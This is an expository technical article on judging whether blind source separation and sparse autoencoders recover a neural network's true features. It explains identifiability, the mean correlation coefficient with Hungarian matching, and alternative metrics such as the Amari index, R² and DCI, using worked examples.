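# Judging whether unsupervised methods recovered a neural network's true features when the ground truth is unknown

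## What it means to recover a network's features

Unsupervised learning methods search data for hidden variables without labelled examples of them. Signal-processing researchers call these variables sources and the search for them blind source separation. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have borrowed the idea. They train a second, smaller model on a network's internal states and hope to recover the variables from which the network built those states. It is hard to tell whether they have succeeded, because nobody has the true sources for a trained network. The usual test in source separation, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), requires them, since it pairs each output with a true source and averages the correlations.

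### Two speakers and two microphones

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, start from a room where two people talk at once and two microphones record them. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

In matrix form this is x = As. The weights depend on the distances between speakers and microphones, and each column of A describes how one voice reaches the two microphones. An engineer who knew A could invert it to recover the voices, but both A and s are unknown.

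Some of the information is gone for good. Let x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂, so that the columns of A are (2, 2) and (3, 1). Now double the first voice and halve its column to (1, 1): the microphones record exactly what they did before. The same goes for flipping a voice's sign along with its column, or for swapping the voices along with their columns. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, puts all of this in one equation, which without its offset terms reads

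As = (APΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹s),

where P is any reordering and Λ any rescaling of the individual sources. The right-hand side is again a mixing matrix times a set of independent sources, so no amount of data can favour one side over the other. By convention, practitioners give every source a variance of one, which leaves only order and sign open.

### When the rest of the answer is unique

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others. A classical theorem, restated in *Estimation of Independent Component Analysis Systems* (2025), shows that A is then determined except for the order and scale of its columns, under the fairly mild conditions that A is invertible and at most one source has a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

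Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate why with a scatter plot of two sources. If each source is uniformly distributed, the points fill a square. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges run along the columns of A, so one could in principle read A off the plot. Two Gaussian sources of equal variance instead form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation and has no edges to show the directions of A's columns.

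Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, prove the result in a few lines for sources with smooth densities. Suppose two analysts each arrive at a set of independent, unit-variance sources that explains the same recordings. Some matrix M converts one set into the other, and because both sets are uncorrelated with unit variance, M can only be a rotation or reflection. Independence makes the logarithm of the joint density a sum of one-variable terms, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. Applied to both sets, this says that

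M diag(d₁, …, dₙ) Mᵀ

must be a diagonal matrix, where dᵢ is the second derivative of the log-density of source i. For non-Gaussian sources the dᵢ change from point to point, and one can choose a point where they all differ. Linear algebra then leaves M no freedom except to reorder the sources and flip their signs. For Gaussian sources the dᵢ are constant and equal, and every rotation passes the test.

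The guarantee fails when the mixing is nonlinear. Suppose x = f(s), where f can be any smooth, invertible function. Georges Darmois showed in the early 1950s how to construct false sources in this setting. The first component is the recording x₁, unchanged. The second is the percentile of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁. This percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁, so the two components are independent, but the first still contains both voices. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes another counterexample, which transforms each true source to make it Gaussian, rotates the result, and then reverses the transformations. The outputs are independent and have the same distribution as the true sources, but each is a blend of them. Theorists have since restored uniqueness for some nonlinear models by adding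 information, such as the order of the data in time or an observed label. Even then, a source s usually can't be distinguished from a distorted version such as s³.

### What counts as the same answer

Any claim of recovery therefore comes with a list of changes that do not matter, its equivalence class. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, define recovery by following the sources through the whole pipeline, from the process that generates the data to the learned encoder's output. The encoder has recovered the sources if the combined map belongs to the permitted class. Their running example is an electrical circuit. With only two of its variables, temperature T and current I, the three standard classes look like this:

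| Equivalence class | What may change | Outputs that count as recovering (T, I) |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | Order, sign and scale | (−3I, 2T) |
| One-variable distortions | Order, plus a smooth invertible function of each source | (tanh T, I³) |
| Any invertible linear map | The sources may mix, as long as the mixing can be undone | (T + I, T − 2I) |

In the last row, all the information survives, but neither output is a thermometer. That is enough for fitting a linear regression on the outputs. But interpretability researchers attach a meaning to each feature separately, so for them recovery up to a linear map is close to no recovery.

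### From microphones to neural networks

At each layer, a neural network represents its input as a vector of numbers, its internal state h. Much interpretability work assumes that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each concept:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

It also assumes superposition, meaning that there are far more directions than the vector has dimensions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates why this might work with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The headline needs only a few concepts from an enormous vocabulary, including tennis, the two players, England and a decisive win. The sum is sparse because almost all of its weights are zero on any one input.

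This is x = As with more speakers than microphones, so even someone who knows A cannot recover s by inverting it. Sparsity has to narrow down the possible solutions instead. In a plane with three directions, a given point is a weighted sum of all three in infinitely many ways. If only one direction may be active at a time, at most one of them can account for the point.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such a sum. In the notation of Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted slightly, it computes

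z = σ(W(h − b)) and ĥ = Dz + b.

The encoder matrix W scores every feature, the function σ sets most of the scores to zero, and the result is the code z, the list of activations. The columns of the dictionary D are the learned directions, and ĥ is the rebuilt state. Training adjusts W, D and b to minimise the reconstruction loss ‖h − ĥ‖². A TopK SAE enforces sparsity directly by keeping only the k largest activations. The older design instead adds to this loss a penalty λ‖z‖₁ on the total size of the activations.

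As in the microphone problem, the scale, sign and order of the features are ambiguous. An SAE trained with the older penalty could reduce that penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening the columns of D to compensate, so designers fix the length of each column at one. Most SAEs also allow only positive activations, which settles the sign, but Nelson and colleagues note that dictionaries then often contain a direction and its near-opposite as two separate features. The order of the features stays arbitrary.

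As Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the training loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and recovering the true directions is a separate endpoint. The hypothesis behind the method is also uncertain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list evidence for it: simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from internal states, and adding a single direction to a state can change a model's behaviour in a targeted way. But they also list representations that no single direction captures, and note that dictionary learning can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. A set of interpretable SAE features is therefore weak evidence that the network stores its concepts as the hypothesis describes.

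### The missing answer key

Recovery can still be measured directly on synthetic data. The experimenter chooses a dictionary of features, generates sparse activations and multiplies the two to produce the data, so the true features are known. Lamsiyah and colleagues report one such experiment with 128 features, counting a feature as recovered if a learned direction aligned with it at 0.9 or better. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with k set to 20, but only 23.4% with k set to 50. Nobody can compute such a percentage for a language model, because its true features are unknown.

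Researchers dispute whether a network has a single correct list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not find one. When they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, some of the features were new, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. They then trained another SAE on the feature directions of a large SAE and found that these often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller SAE, which suggests that the large SAE's features were not basic units.

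Peng and colleagues disagree. They prove that if a sufficiently well-behaved sparse dictionary exists, it is the only efficient one, and they test predictions from this result on two text-embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger SAE. Some broad features became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then returned in still larger dictionaries, as their theory predicts.

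The two results conflict less than the titles suggest, since Peng and colleagues also expect small dictionaries to be incomplete. It is still unclear whether the features of a large dictionary are themselves compounds. A 70% survival rate is hard to reconcile with the view that features are just by-products of dictionary size, but 30% of features still do not have a match at every larger width. The uniqueness theorem also assumes that the dictionary exists, which is itself in question. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and to avoid calling them the true features.

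Even a system that physicists understand completely can lack a single correct list of variables. In Joshi and colleagues' circuit, the resistance R depends on the temperature T, and the voltage V equals the current I times R. An instrument can measure all four quantities, but only two can vary freely. A method that returns (T, I) and one that returns (T, R, I, V) both describe the circuit correctly, at different levels of detail.

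### Correct and consistent

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work often ran together. A method has statistical identifiability if independent training runs reach the same solution. Formally, for any two runs that attain the lowest possible loss, with outputs f and f′, some transformation t in the equivalence class satisfies

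‖f − t(f′)‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Structural identifiability puts the true sources u in place of the second run and requires ‖t(f) − u‖ ≤ ε. If every run lands near the truth, the runs also land near one another, so structural identifiability brings statistical identifiability with it.

The reverse does not hold, as the two-microphone example shows. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular axes along which the data vary most. For the mixture above, with unit-variance sources, its first axis lies at about 30 degrees, between the true columns at 45 and 18 degrees. Given enough data, PCA returns that axis every time, but it cannot return both columns because they are not perpendicular.

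Only statistical identifiability can be measured on a real network. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and expressed the average mismatch between their internal states as a fraction of the states' overall spread. The mismatch was 0.219 when they allowed only a reordering of the coordinates and 0.131 when they allowed the best linear map. The measured agreement between two runs therefore depends on the equivalence class the evaluator chooses.

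In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues state that nobody can evaluate the structural identifiability of SAEs without access to the true concepts. Poor agreement between runs does rule it out, since two dictionaries that differ substantially cannot both be the true one. However, the definitions assume perfectly optimised models and unlimited data. Real runs have neither, so some disagreement may come from unfinished training rather than ambiguity in the problem.

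### Three claims of rising strength

Saying that a method "found the features" of a network can mean any of three things. The most modest claim is that the features are reproducible, meaning that training the SAE again from another random starting point produces the same ones. Anyone with enough compute can check this. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features persist across runs, and frequent, semantically clear features persist more reliably than rare ones.

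A stronger claim is that the features are the unique sparse description of the data, meaning that no other dictionary reconstructs the internal states as accurately with as few active features. Retraining alone cannot establish this, because the training procedure may consistently converge on one of several equally good dictionaries, much as PCA always returns perpendicular axes. When some directions in a dictionary lie close together, different sparse combinations can also produce the same state, and Barez and colleagues think such crowding is probably unavoidable in large language models. Support for uniqueness has to come from a theorem whose conditions the data meet, or from a thorough search for other equally good dictionaries.

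The strongest claim is that the features are the variables the network computes with. Even a perfect description of the network's states would not establish this, because a state can carry information that later layers do not use. The natural test is to change a feature and observe the output, but this can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and co-workers in which the edited direction had two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could influence the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried a signal from the first part to the second and changed the model's answer through a route that the unedited network did not use. The test can also miss a feature that the network does use, because a redundant pathway may supply the same information when the feature is removed.

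## Computing the mean correlation coefficient when the sources are known

Correct outputs may still differ from the true sources in order, sign and scale, so an evaluator can't just subtract one from the other. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows for these differences because correlation doesn't depend on scale, taking absolute values removes the sign, and a matching step pairs each output with a source.

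### Correlate, match, average

Suppose a computer has generated d sources s₁, …, s_d and mixed them, and an algorithm has returned d estimates ŝ₁, …, ŝ_d for the same samples. The evaluator correlates every source with every estimate and drops the signs, which gives a table with entries

C(i, j) = |corr(sᵢ, ŝⱼ)|.

The evaluator then pairs each source with one estimate, using no estimate twice, so that the total of the paired entries is as high as possible. MCC is the average over these pairs:

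MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σᵢ C(i, π(i)),

where π(i) is the estimate paired with source i. A score of 1 means that every source reappears among the estimates, apart from order, sign, scale and a constant offset.

The matching step is the one that can go wrong. Take this table:

| | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 | Estimate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Source 2 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
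| Source 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Estimate 1 resembles both source 1 and source 2. Matching each source to its best estimate gives an average of (0.60 + 0.57 + 0.55)/3 = 0.573, but uses estimate 1 twice. A common fix is to accept the largest entry in the table, cross out its row and column, and repeat. That pairs source 1 with estimate 1 (0.60) and source 3 with estimate 3 (0.55), which leaves source 2 with estimate 2 (0.08) and lowers the average to 0.41. The best one-to-one matching pairs source 1 with estimate 2 (0.55), source 2 with estimate 1 (0.57), and source 3 with estimate 3 (0.55), for an average of 0.557.

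In *CorrIndex*, Sobhani, Comon and colleagues (2022) describe both kinds of error. Any error from free choice overstates the algorithm's performance, while any error from greedy choice understates it. The greedy method they examine goes through the table column by column, so its result also depends on the column order. On the table above, it gives 0.25 from left to right and the correct 0.557 from right to left. In one experiment, they compared 100 strongly overlapping directions with a noisy copy of them. Exact matching gave a relative error of 0.86, free choice 0.37 and the column-by-column method 1.05.

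### How the Hungarian algorithm finds the matching

With three sources, one can check all six matchings, but twenty sources allow more than 10¹⁸. The Hungarian algorithm avoids checking them all by using the fact that subtracting a constant from every entry in a row or column changes the total of every matching by the same amount, so the best matching stays the best.

The algorithm works with costs, here 1 − C(i, j), and looks for the cheapest matching. In the example the smallest costs in the three rows are 0.40, 0.43 and 0.45. After subtracting these from their rows, the smallest entry left in the second column is 0.05, and subtracting that as well gives:

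| | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 | Estimate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Source 2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Source 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |

No entry is negative, so no matching can have a total below zero. The only zero for source 2 is at estimate 1, so source 1 is matched to estimate 2 and source 3 to estimate 3. This matching has a total of zero, so it is optimal. On larger tables, the first subtractions usually leave too few zeros for a full matching, and the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns by constants until there are enough.

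The original Hungarian algorithm needs on the order of N⁴ operations for N sources. Sobhani and colleagues put the best exact methods at about 8N³ and approximate "auction" methods at about N². The choice of algorithm hardly matters for 100 directions, where the Hungarian algorithm took 4.5 milliseconds on a laptop. It starts to matter for an SAE with 16,384 features, where 8N³ is about 35 trillion operations.

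### Pearson or rank correlation

The Pearson correlation measures how close two variables come to lying on a straight line. If a source has a normal distribution and the algorithm returns its cube, the Pearson correlation is only 3/√15, or about 0.77, even though taking cube roots would recover the source. Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank before correlating, so it is 1 in this case.

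Whether to use Pearson or Spearman correlation depends on the equivalence class. Many theorems about nonlinear mixing guarantee recovery only up to a smooth invertible function of each source. Such functions are monotonic, so Spearman gives this kind of recovery a perfect score. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott et al., 2020) uses Spearman because it assumes only a monotonic relationship. If a theorem guarantees recovery up to order and scale, Pearson is the better test, because Spearman would not detect a monotonic distortion that the theorem rules out.

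Transforming individual sources can lower the Pearson version of the score. For example, a source that is symmetric around zero has a Pearson correlation of zero with its own square. Rank correlation doesn't help here, because squaring is not invertible. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on nonlinear ICA, nevertheless describes the Pearson version as unaffected by such transformations and uses squared sources as its illustration. A low Pearson score is therefore only weak evidence against recovery up to one-variable distortions, though a high one is good evidence for it.

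Two other approaches keep Pearson correlation and handle the distortion separately. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, knew from their theory which function of each source the method should return, so they applied that function to the true sources before correlating. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) instead matches sources to estimates by their raw correlations, trains a small neural network on half the samples of each pair to undo the distortion, and computes the correlation on the other half. This is more flexible than using ranks, but because the matching still comes first, a badly distorted source may be paired with the wrong estimate.

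### Correlating activations or comparing directions

So far the table has compared activations, meaning how strongly each source or estimate is present on each sample. When the mixing is linear, one can fill the table with directions instead, using the absolute cosine of the angle between a true column aᵢ and an estimated column âⱼ:

C(i, j) = |aᵢ · âⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖âⱼ‖).

The matching and averaging stay the same. Between a learned dictionary and a known true one, this gives the ground-truth MCC, or GT-MCC.

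The two versions can give very different scores. In the two-microphone example, the true columns were (2, 2) and (3, 1). Suppose an engineer has found both exactly, so the cosine version gives 1.00, but then estimates each voice by taking the dot product of the recording with that voice's column, when they should have inverted the matrix. The columns are only 27 degrees apart, so each estimate also contains the other voice. The outputs are proportional to s₁ + s₂ and 4s₁ + 5s₂, and if the voices are independent with equal variance, the activation version of MCC is 0.74.

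The cosine version therefore tests whether the method found the right feature directions, and the activation version tests whether it correctly measures how active each feature is on each input. An SAE stores the directions in its dictionary and computes the activations with a separate encoder, so either can be wrong on its own. Cosines need no data once training is over, whereas correlations for a feature that is active on one input in 100,000 need a very large sample. But cosines can't be used when the mixing is nonlinear, because the sources then have no directions to compare. Papers on nonlinear ICA use correlations between activations instead.

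### Unequal numbers and fresh samples

When there are more sources than estimates, or the reverse, a one-to-one matching leaves some unmatched, and the evaluator has to decide whether to count them in the mean. Suppose there are ten sources and the algorithm returns six estimates, each a perfect copy of a different source. Dividing the sum of the matched correlations by six, the size of the smaller set, gives 1.0, while dividing by ten gives 0.6. If the algorithm instead returns 40 estimates that include perfect copies of all ten sources, dividing by ten gives 1.0 and dividing by 40 gives 0.25.

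When there are more estimates than true factors, Klindt and colleagues divide by the number of true factors. This makes sense for testing whether the algorithm found every source, since extra outputs do no harm to someone looking for a particular one. Dividing by the number of estimates is better if somebody plans to interpret all the outputs and would waste effort on the other 30. Dividing by the size of the larger set penalises both omissions and surplus estimates, but the score alone doesn't show which occurred. Joshi and colleagues score only the matched pairs, so an encoder that keeps only one factor out of ten still gets a perfect MCC. An MCC between sets of different sizes is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the divisor.

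Matching and scoring on the same samples tends to inflate the score, because the matching picks the largest total in a table that contains sampling noise, and noise will have raised some of the chosen correlations. *ICE-BeeM* avoids this by choosing the matching on the first half of the test data and computing the correlations on the second half. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) splits its samples in the same way. Each step then uses only half the data. A small upward bias remains, because taking absolute values turns negative noise into positive noise. The evaluator could remove that as well by fixing each pair's sign on the first half.

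The split matters more if the evaluator fits anything more flexible than a matching. *ICE-BeeM* also reports a weaker version of the score, computed after fitting the best linear map between the two sets. A linear map has many more parameters than a matching, so it can fit much more noise.

### Other measures, tried on one wrong answer

PCA makes a useful test case for comparing MCC with its alternatives, because its answer to the two-microphone problem is known to be wrong: each output blends the two voices. With unit-variance sources, the absolute correlations are:

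| | PCA output 1 | PCA output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice 1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Voice 2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The activation version of MCC is 0.75.

Researchers in linear source separation often use the Amari index, which compares the mixing matrices directly. It starts from S = A⁻¹Â, where Â is the estimated mixing matrix. If Â is correct apart from order and scale, S has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. The index adds up everything else, relative to the largest entry:

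Amari = Σᵢ (Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |Sᵢₖ| − 1) + Σⱼ (Σᵢ |Sᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |Sₖⱼ| − 1).

An Amari index of zero means perfect recovery, and computing it requires no explicit matching. For two sources the maximum is 4, and PCA (with its outputs scaled to unit variance) gets 3.53. The Amari index and MCC test the same equivalence class, but their values for the same failure are very different. The index also requires an inverse, which an SAE dictionary lacks because it has more directions than dimensions. Using a pseudo-inverse, the usual substitute, doesn't solve this, because S is then not the identity matrix even if Â equals A, so a perfect dictionary gets a nonzero error.

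Sobhani and colleagues proposed CorrIndex as a cheaper alternative that stays between 0 and 1. It uses the table of cosines between columns:

CorrIndex = (1/2N) [Σᵢ (1 − maxₖ C(i, k)) + Σⱼ (1 − maxₖ C(k, j))].

CorrIndex is provably zero only if the two sets of columns agree up to order and sign. Computing it took 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 4.5 for the Hungarian algorithm. When the columns don't agree, CorrIndex is lenient, because it takes the best entry in every row and column of the cosine matrix without requiring a one-to-one matching. PCA's first axis has a cosine of about 0.97 with both true columns, so it counts as a match for both. CorrIndex for PCA is therefore 0.20, whereas one minus the average cosine under one-to-one matching is 0.38.

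Audio engineers usually report a signal-to-interference ratio (SIR). They split each output into the part that comes from its matched source, the part that leaks in from the other sources, and any remaining noise or artefacts, and compare the power of the first two in decibels:

SIR = 10 log₁₀ (‖target part‖² / ‖interference part‖²).

For a noise-free blend of independent sources, this is 10 log₁₀ (r² / (1 − r²)), where r is the correlation with the matched source. PCA's 0.75 becomes 1.1 decibels, so the wanted voice is barely louder than the other. A correlation of 0.99 becomes about 17 decibels, and 0.995 about 20. Decibels therefore make it easier to tell apart good algorithms whose correlations would all round to 1.

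The regression measures drop the one-to-one matching altogether. R² is the share of a source's variance that a regression on all the estimates together can explain:

R² = 1 − Σ (s − prediction)² / Σ (s − mean of s)²,

averaged over the sources. With linear regression, PCA gets a perfect 1.00, because the two outputs jointly determine both voices. The table of correlations shows why. When the outputs are uncorrelated, R² is the sum of the squared entries along a source's row, and 0.66² + 0.75² = 1. MCC keeps only one entry per row. Linear R² therefore tests recovery up to any invertible linear map, and nonlinear regression weakens the test further, to whether the information is still there in some form.

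DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, also starts from a regression but looks at how it uses the estimates. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of estimate i for predicting source j, and let Pᵢⱼ be the same numbers rescaled so that each estimate's importances add up to one. With d sources, the disentanglement of estimate i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_d Pᵢⱼ.

An estimate's disentanglement is 1 if it helps to predict only one source, and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. The overall score weights the estimates by their total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each source, to measure whether a single estimate captures it. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. With the sizes of the regression coefficients as importances, PCA's disentanglement is 0.003. Duplicate estimates of a source lower only completeness, because disentanglement allows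 several estimates to predict the same source.

| Measure | Perfect score | Changes that leave a perfect score intact | PCA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, Pearson | 1 | Order, sign, scale | 0.75 |
| MCC, Spearman | 1 | Order, plus any increasing or decreasing function of each source | Depends on the sources' distribution |
| Amari index | 0 | Order, sign, scale | 3.53 (worst: 4) |
| CorrIndex | 0 | Order, sign and length of the columns | 0.20 |
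| SIR | Unlimited | Order, sign, scale | 1.1 dB |
| R², linear | 1 | Any invertible linear map | 1.00 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | Order, scale and duplicates; one-variable distortions if the regression is flexible enough | 0.003 |

Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) also found a gap between MCC and R² in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, where they tried to recover the physical state of simulated systems from video. One of their methods reached an R² of 1.000 and an MCC of 0.679 on a robotics dataset, and an older method reached 0.998 and 0.714 on a falling-body dataset. They conclude that the representations keep nearly all the information about the state even though individual coordinates don't correspond to individual physical variables. That may well be right, but they used Pearson correlation for MCC and nonlinear regression for R², and their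 theorem allows each coordinate an arbitrary invertible distortion. Some of the gap could therefore come from coordinates that match the right variables but distort them nonlinearly. A rank correlation would help to separate the two explanations.

In *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use MCC for theorems that guarantee recovery of individual variables, and R² for theorems that guarantee only approximate recovery of the variables as a group.

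### How MCC became the default

MCC spread through nonlinear ICA along with the first theorems showing that sources could be recovered there. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2016 that sources can be recovered after nonlinear mixing if their distributions change over time. Their method trains a network to predict which time window a sample came from. To test it, they generated 20 artificial sources, mixed them with another network, and reported "mean correlation coefficients" between the estimates and the functions of the sources they expected to recover. They described the measure in half a sentence and didn't mention a step for matching estimates to sources.

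The matching appears in a follow-up, *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018), which extended the theory to other kinds of side information and reported Pearson correlations "after optimal matching and sign flipping". In a second experiment, the theory did not determine the signs, so the paper correlated absolute values. *Robust contrastive learning and nonlinear ICA in the presence of outliers* (2019) used the experimental set-up of another paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka and reported mean absolute correlations as well.

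In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) described the procedure in the form that later papers repeat, computing all pairwise correlations and then finding an optimal assignment. They called it "a standard measure used in ICA". Their method, iVAE, scored above 95% on five artificial sources, while three other autoencoders failed to recover them. iVAE then became a common baseline, and Sandilya and colleagues and Li and colleagues still compare their methods with it. Shared code probably also helped the measure spread, since Klindt and colleagues credit their matching step to a code release by Morioka. In 2020, *ICE-BeeM*, from the same group as iVAE, also used the score to compare pairs of training runs on real images, whose true sources are unknown.

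Joshi and colleagues measured how widely MCC is used. They searched major machine learning venues from 2020 to 2025 for papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, a neighbouring field that looks for hidden variables with cause-and-effect relations. MCC was the most common choice, used in 25 of the 62 papers they found, while nine used R² and two used DCI. Several used no standard measure and relied on the training objective or on visual inspection. MCC appeared in 61% of the nonlinear ICA papers, where it is the default, but in only 29% of those on causal representation learning.

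## When the score misleads even with known sources

An evaluator can know the sources, compute MCC correctly and still get a misleading score. Joshi and colleagues worked out when this happens for MCC and two alternatives, R² and DCI. They drew sources from a distribution they chose and used a formula, rather than a trained encoder, to turn them into outputs that an encoder might have produced. They therefore knew in advance whether the outputs recovered the sources, and could attribute any wrong score to the measure. Most tests used five sources, 1,000 samples and five random seeds. For R² and DCI, which need a regression, they fitted it on 80% of the samples and tested it on the rest.

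They set four requirements for a measure's score. It should not depend on how strongly the sources correlate with one another. It should drop when, and only when, the outputs leave out information about the sources. It should not change merely because the encoder has more outputs than there are sources. Finally, it should be near zero for random outputs. Whether a measure meets this last requirement depends on chance levels and sample size, so more data would fix a failure there but not failures of the other three.

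MCC and R² stayed near 1 for every source distribution tested when the outputs were clearly correct, with each a rescaled copy of one source. MCC can mislead when outputs mix, omit or split up the sources.

### Correlated sources

Take three sources with a variance of one. Sources 2 and 3 have correlation r, and source 1 is uncorrelated with both. An encoder returns source 1 perfectly but lets the other two leak into each other with weight e, between 0 and 1:

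ŝ₁ = s₁
ŝ₂ = s₂ + e·s₃
ŝ₃ = e·s₂ + s₃

The covariance of s₂ with ŝ₂ is 1 + e·r, and the variance of ŝ₂ is 1 + e² + 2e·r. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

corr(s₂, ŝ₂) = (1 + e·r) / √(1 + e² + 2e·r),

and source 3 has the same correlation with ŝ₃. Swapping the two pairs would put e + r in the numerator, which is never larger in size, so the matching leaves them as they are. MCC is the average of 1 and two copies of this correlation.

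The table shows results for a partial leak (e = 0.5) and a complete merger (e = 1), where outputs 2 and 3 both equal s₂ + s₃. R² comes from a linear regression on all three outputs.

| Correlation r | MCC, e = 0.5 | R², e = 0.5 | MCC, e = 1 | R², e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.911 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.930 | 1.00 | 0.805 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.963 | 1.00 | 0.911 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.985 | 1.00 | 0.966 | 0.93 |

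For the partial leak, MCC rises from 0.93 to 0.985 as r goes from 0 to 0.8, even though the encoder doesn't change. This happens because s₃ equals r·s₂ plus a remainder uncorrelated with s₂. Only the remainder contaminates the output, and it shrinks as r grows. MCC is lowest at r = −e and approaches 1 as r approaches −1 or 1. After a complete merger, MCC is still 0.966 at r = 0.8, although nobody could distinguish source 2 from source 3 using the outputs.

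MCC is arguably right on these data, because ŝ₂ is an excellent stand-in for source 2, but that holds only while the sources stay correlated. If they later varied independently, the correlation between s₂ and ŝ₂ would drop from 0.98 to 0.89 in the partial-leak case.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, had already objected to using MCC on related sources, but overstated the problem. They write that MCC would be 1 for a mixture of this kind, but the formula gives 0.93 when the sources are uncorrelated and reaches 1 only in the limit.

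Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated sources. R² is constant for the partial leak because a regression can undo any invertible mixture, but for the same reason it cannot detect the leak. An evaluator who switches from MCC to R² no longer tests whether each output matches one source. Once information is lost, correlation inflates R² too, as the last column shows.

Yao and colleagues showed in a simulation that R² is a poor measure of what an output contains. They took three causally related sources and three models, each meant to return only source 1, and predicted every source from each model's output.

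| Model | R², source 1 | R², source 2 | R², source 3 | Mismatches (T-MEX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Poorly trained | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Well trained, then mixed with sources 2 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

Source 1 helps to predict sources 2 and 3, so the well-trained model has R² values of 0.75 and 0.80 for them even though its output should not contain them. Deliberately mixing sources 2 and 3 into the output lowered their R².

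The last column is their own proposal, T-MEX. For each output and source, a statistical test checks whether the output still depends on that source when all the other sources are fixed. T-MEX counts the results that differ from the theory's predictions, so lower is better. In the leak example, ŝ₂ still varies with s₃ when s₁ and s₂ are fixed, so the test can detect the leak at any correlation short of ±1, given enough samples. The drawback is that each result is only yes or no, so with enough data, a trace of another source counts as much as a heavy mixture.

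DCI has the opposite problem from MCC. With ten sources, its disentanglement score fell to nearly zero for almost any linear mixing, even mild mixing. Joshi and colleagues count this as an error because an invertible mixture loses no information and noise would get a similar score. Their objection is fair if a theorem guarantees recovery only up to a linear map. For interpretability, a low score for a mixture is closer to correct, but the score would be more useful if it distinguished mild from severe mixing.

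For SAEs, the inflation is likely to be small for most pairs of concepts and large for those that nearly always appear together, such as the parts of a fixed phrase. Many concepts in text occur together, but most are rare, and rare concepts must coincide very often to be strongly correlated. For example, two concepts that each appear in 1% of inputs have a correlation of 0.8 only if each is present about 80% of the time that the other is.

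Those may also be the pairs that an SAE is most likely to mix. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that when an SAE has fewer features than the data and some of the true features are correlated, it merges components of the correlated ones because this lowers the reconstruction error. They think both conditions almost certainly hold for SAEs trained on language models. Correlation would then cause the mixing and also keep the activation version of MCC from detecting it. The cosine version avoids this blind spot because it compares directions. If two true directions are perpendicular and the SAE learns the first plus half of the second, the cosine with the first is 0.89 however correlated their activations are. It therefore makes sense to report the cosine version as well on synthetic data with correlated sources.

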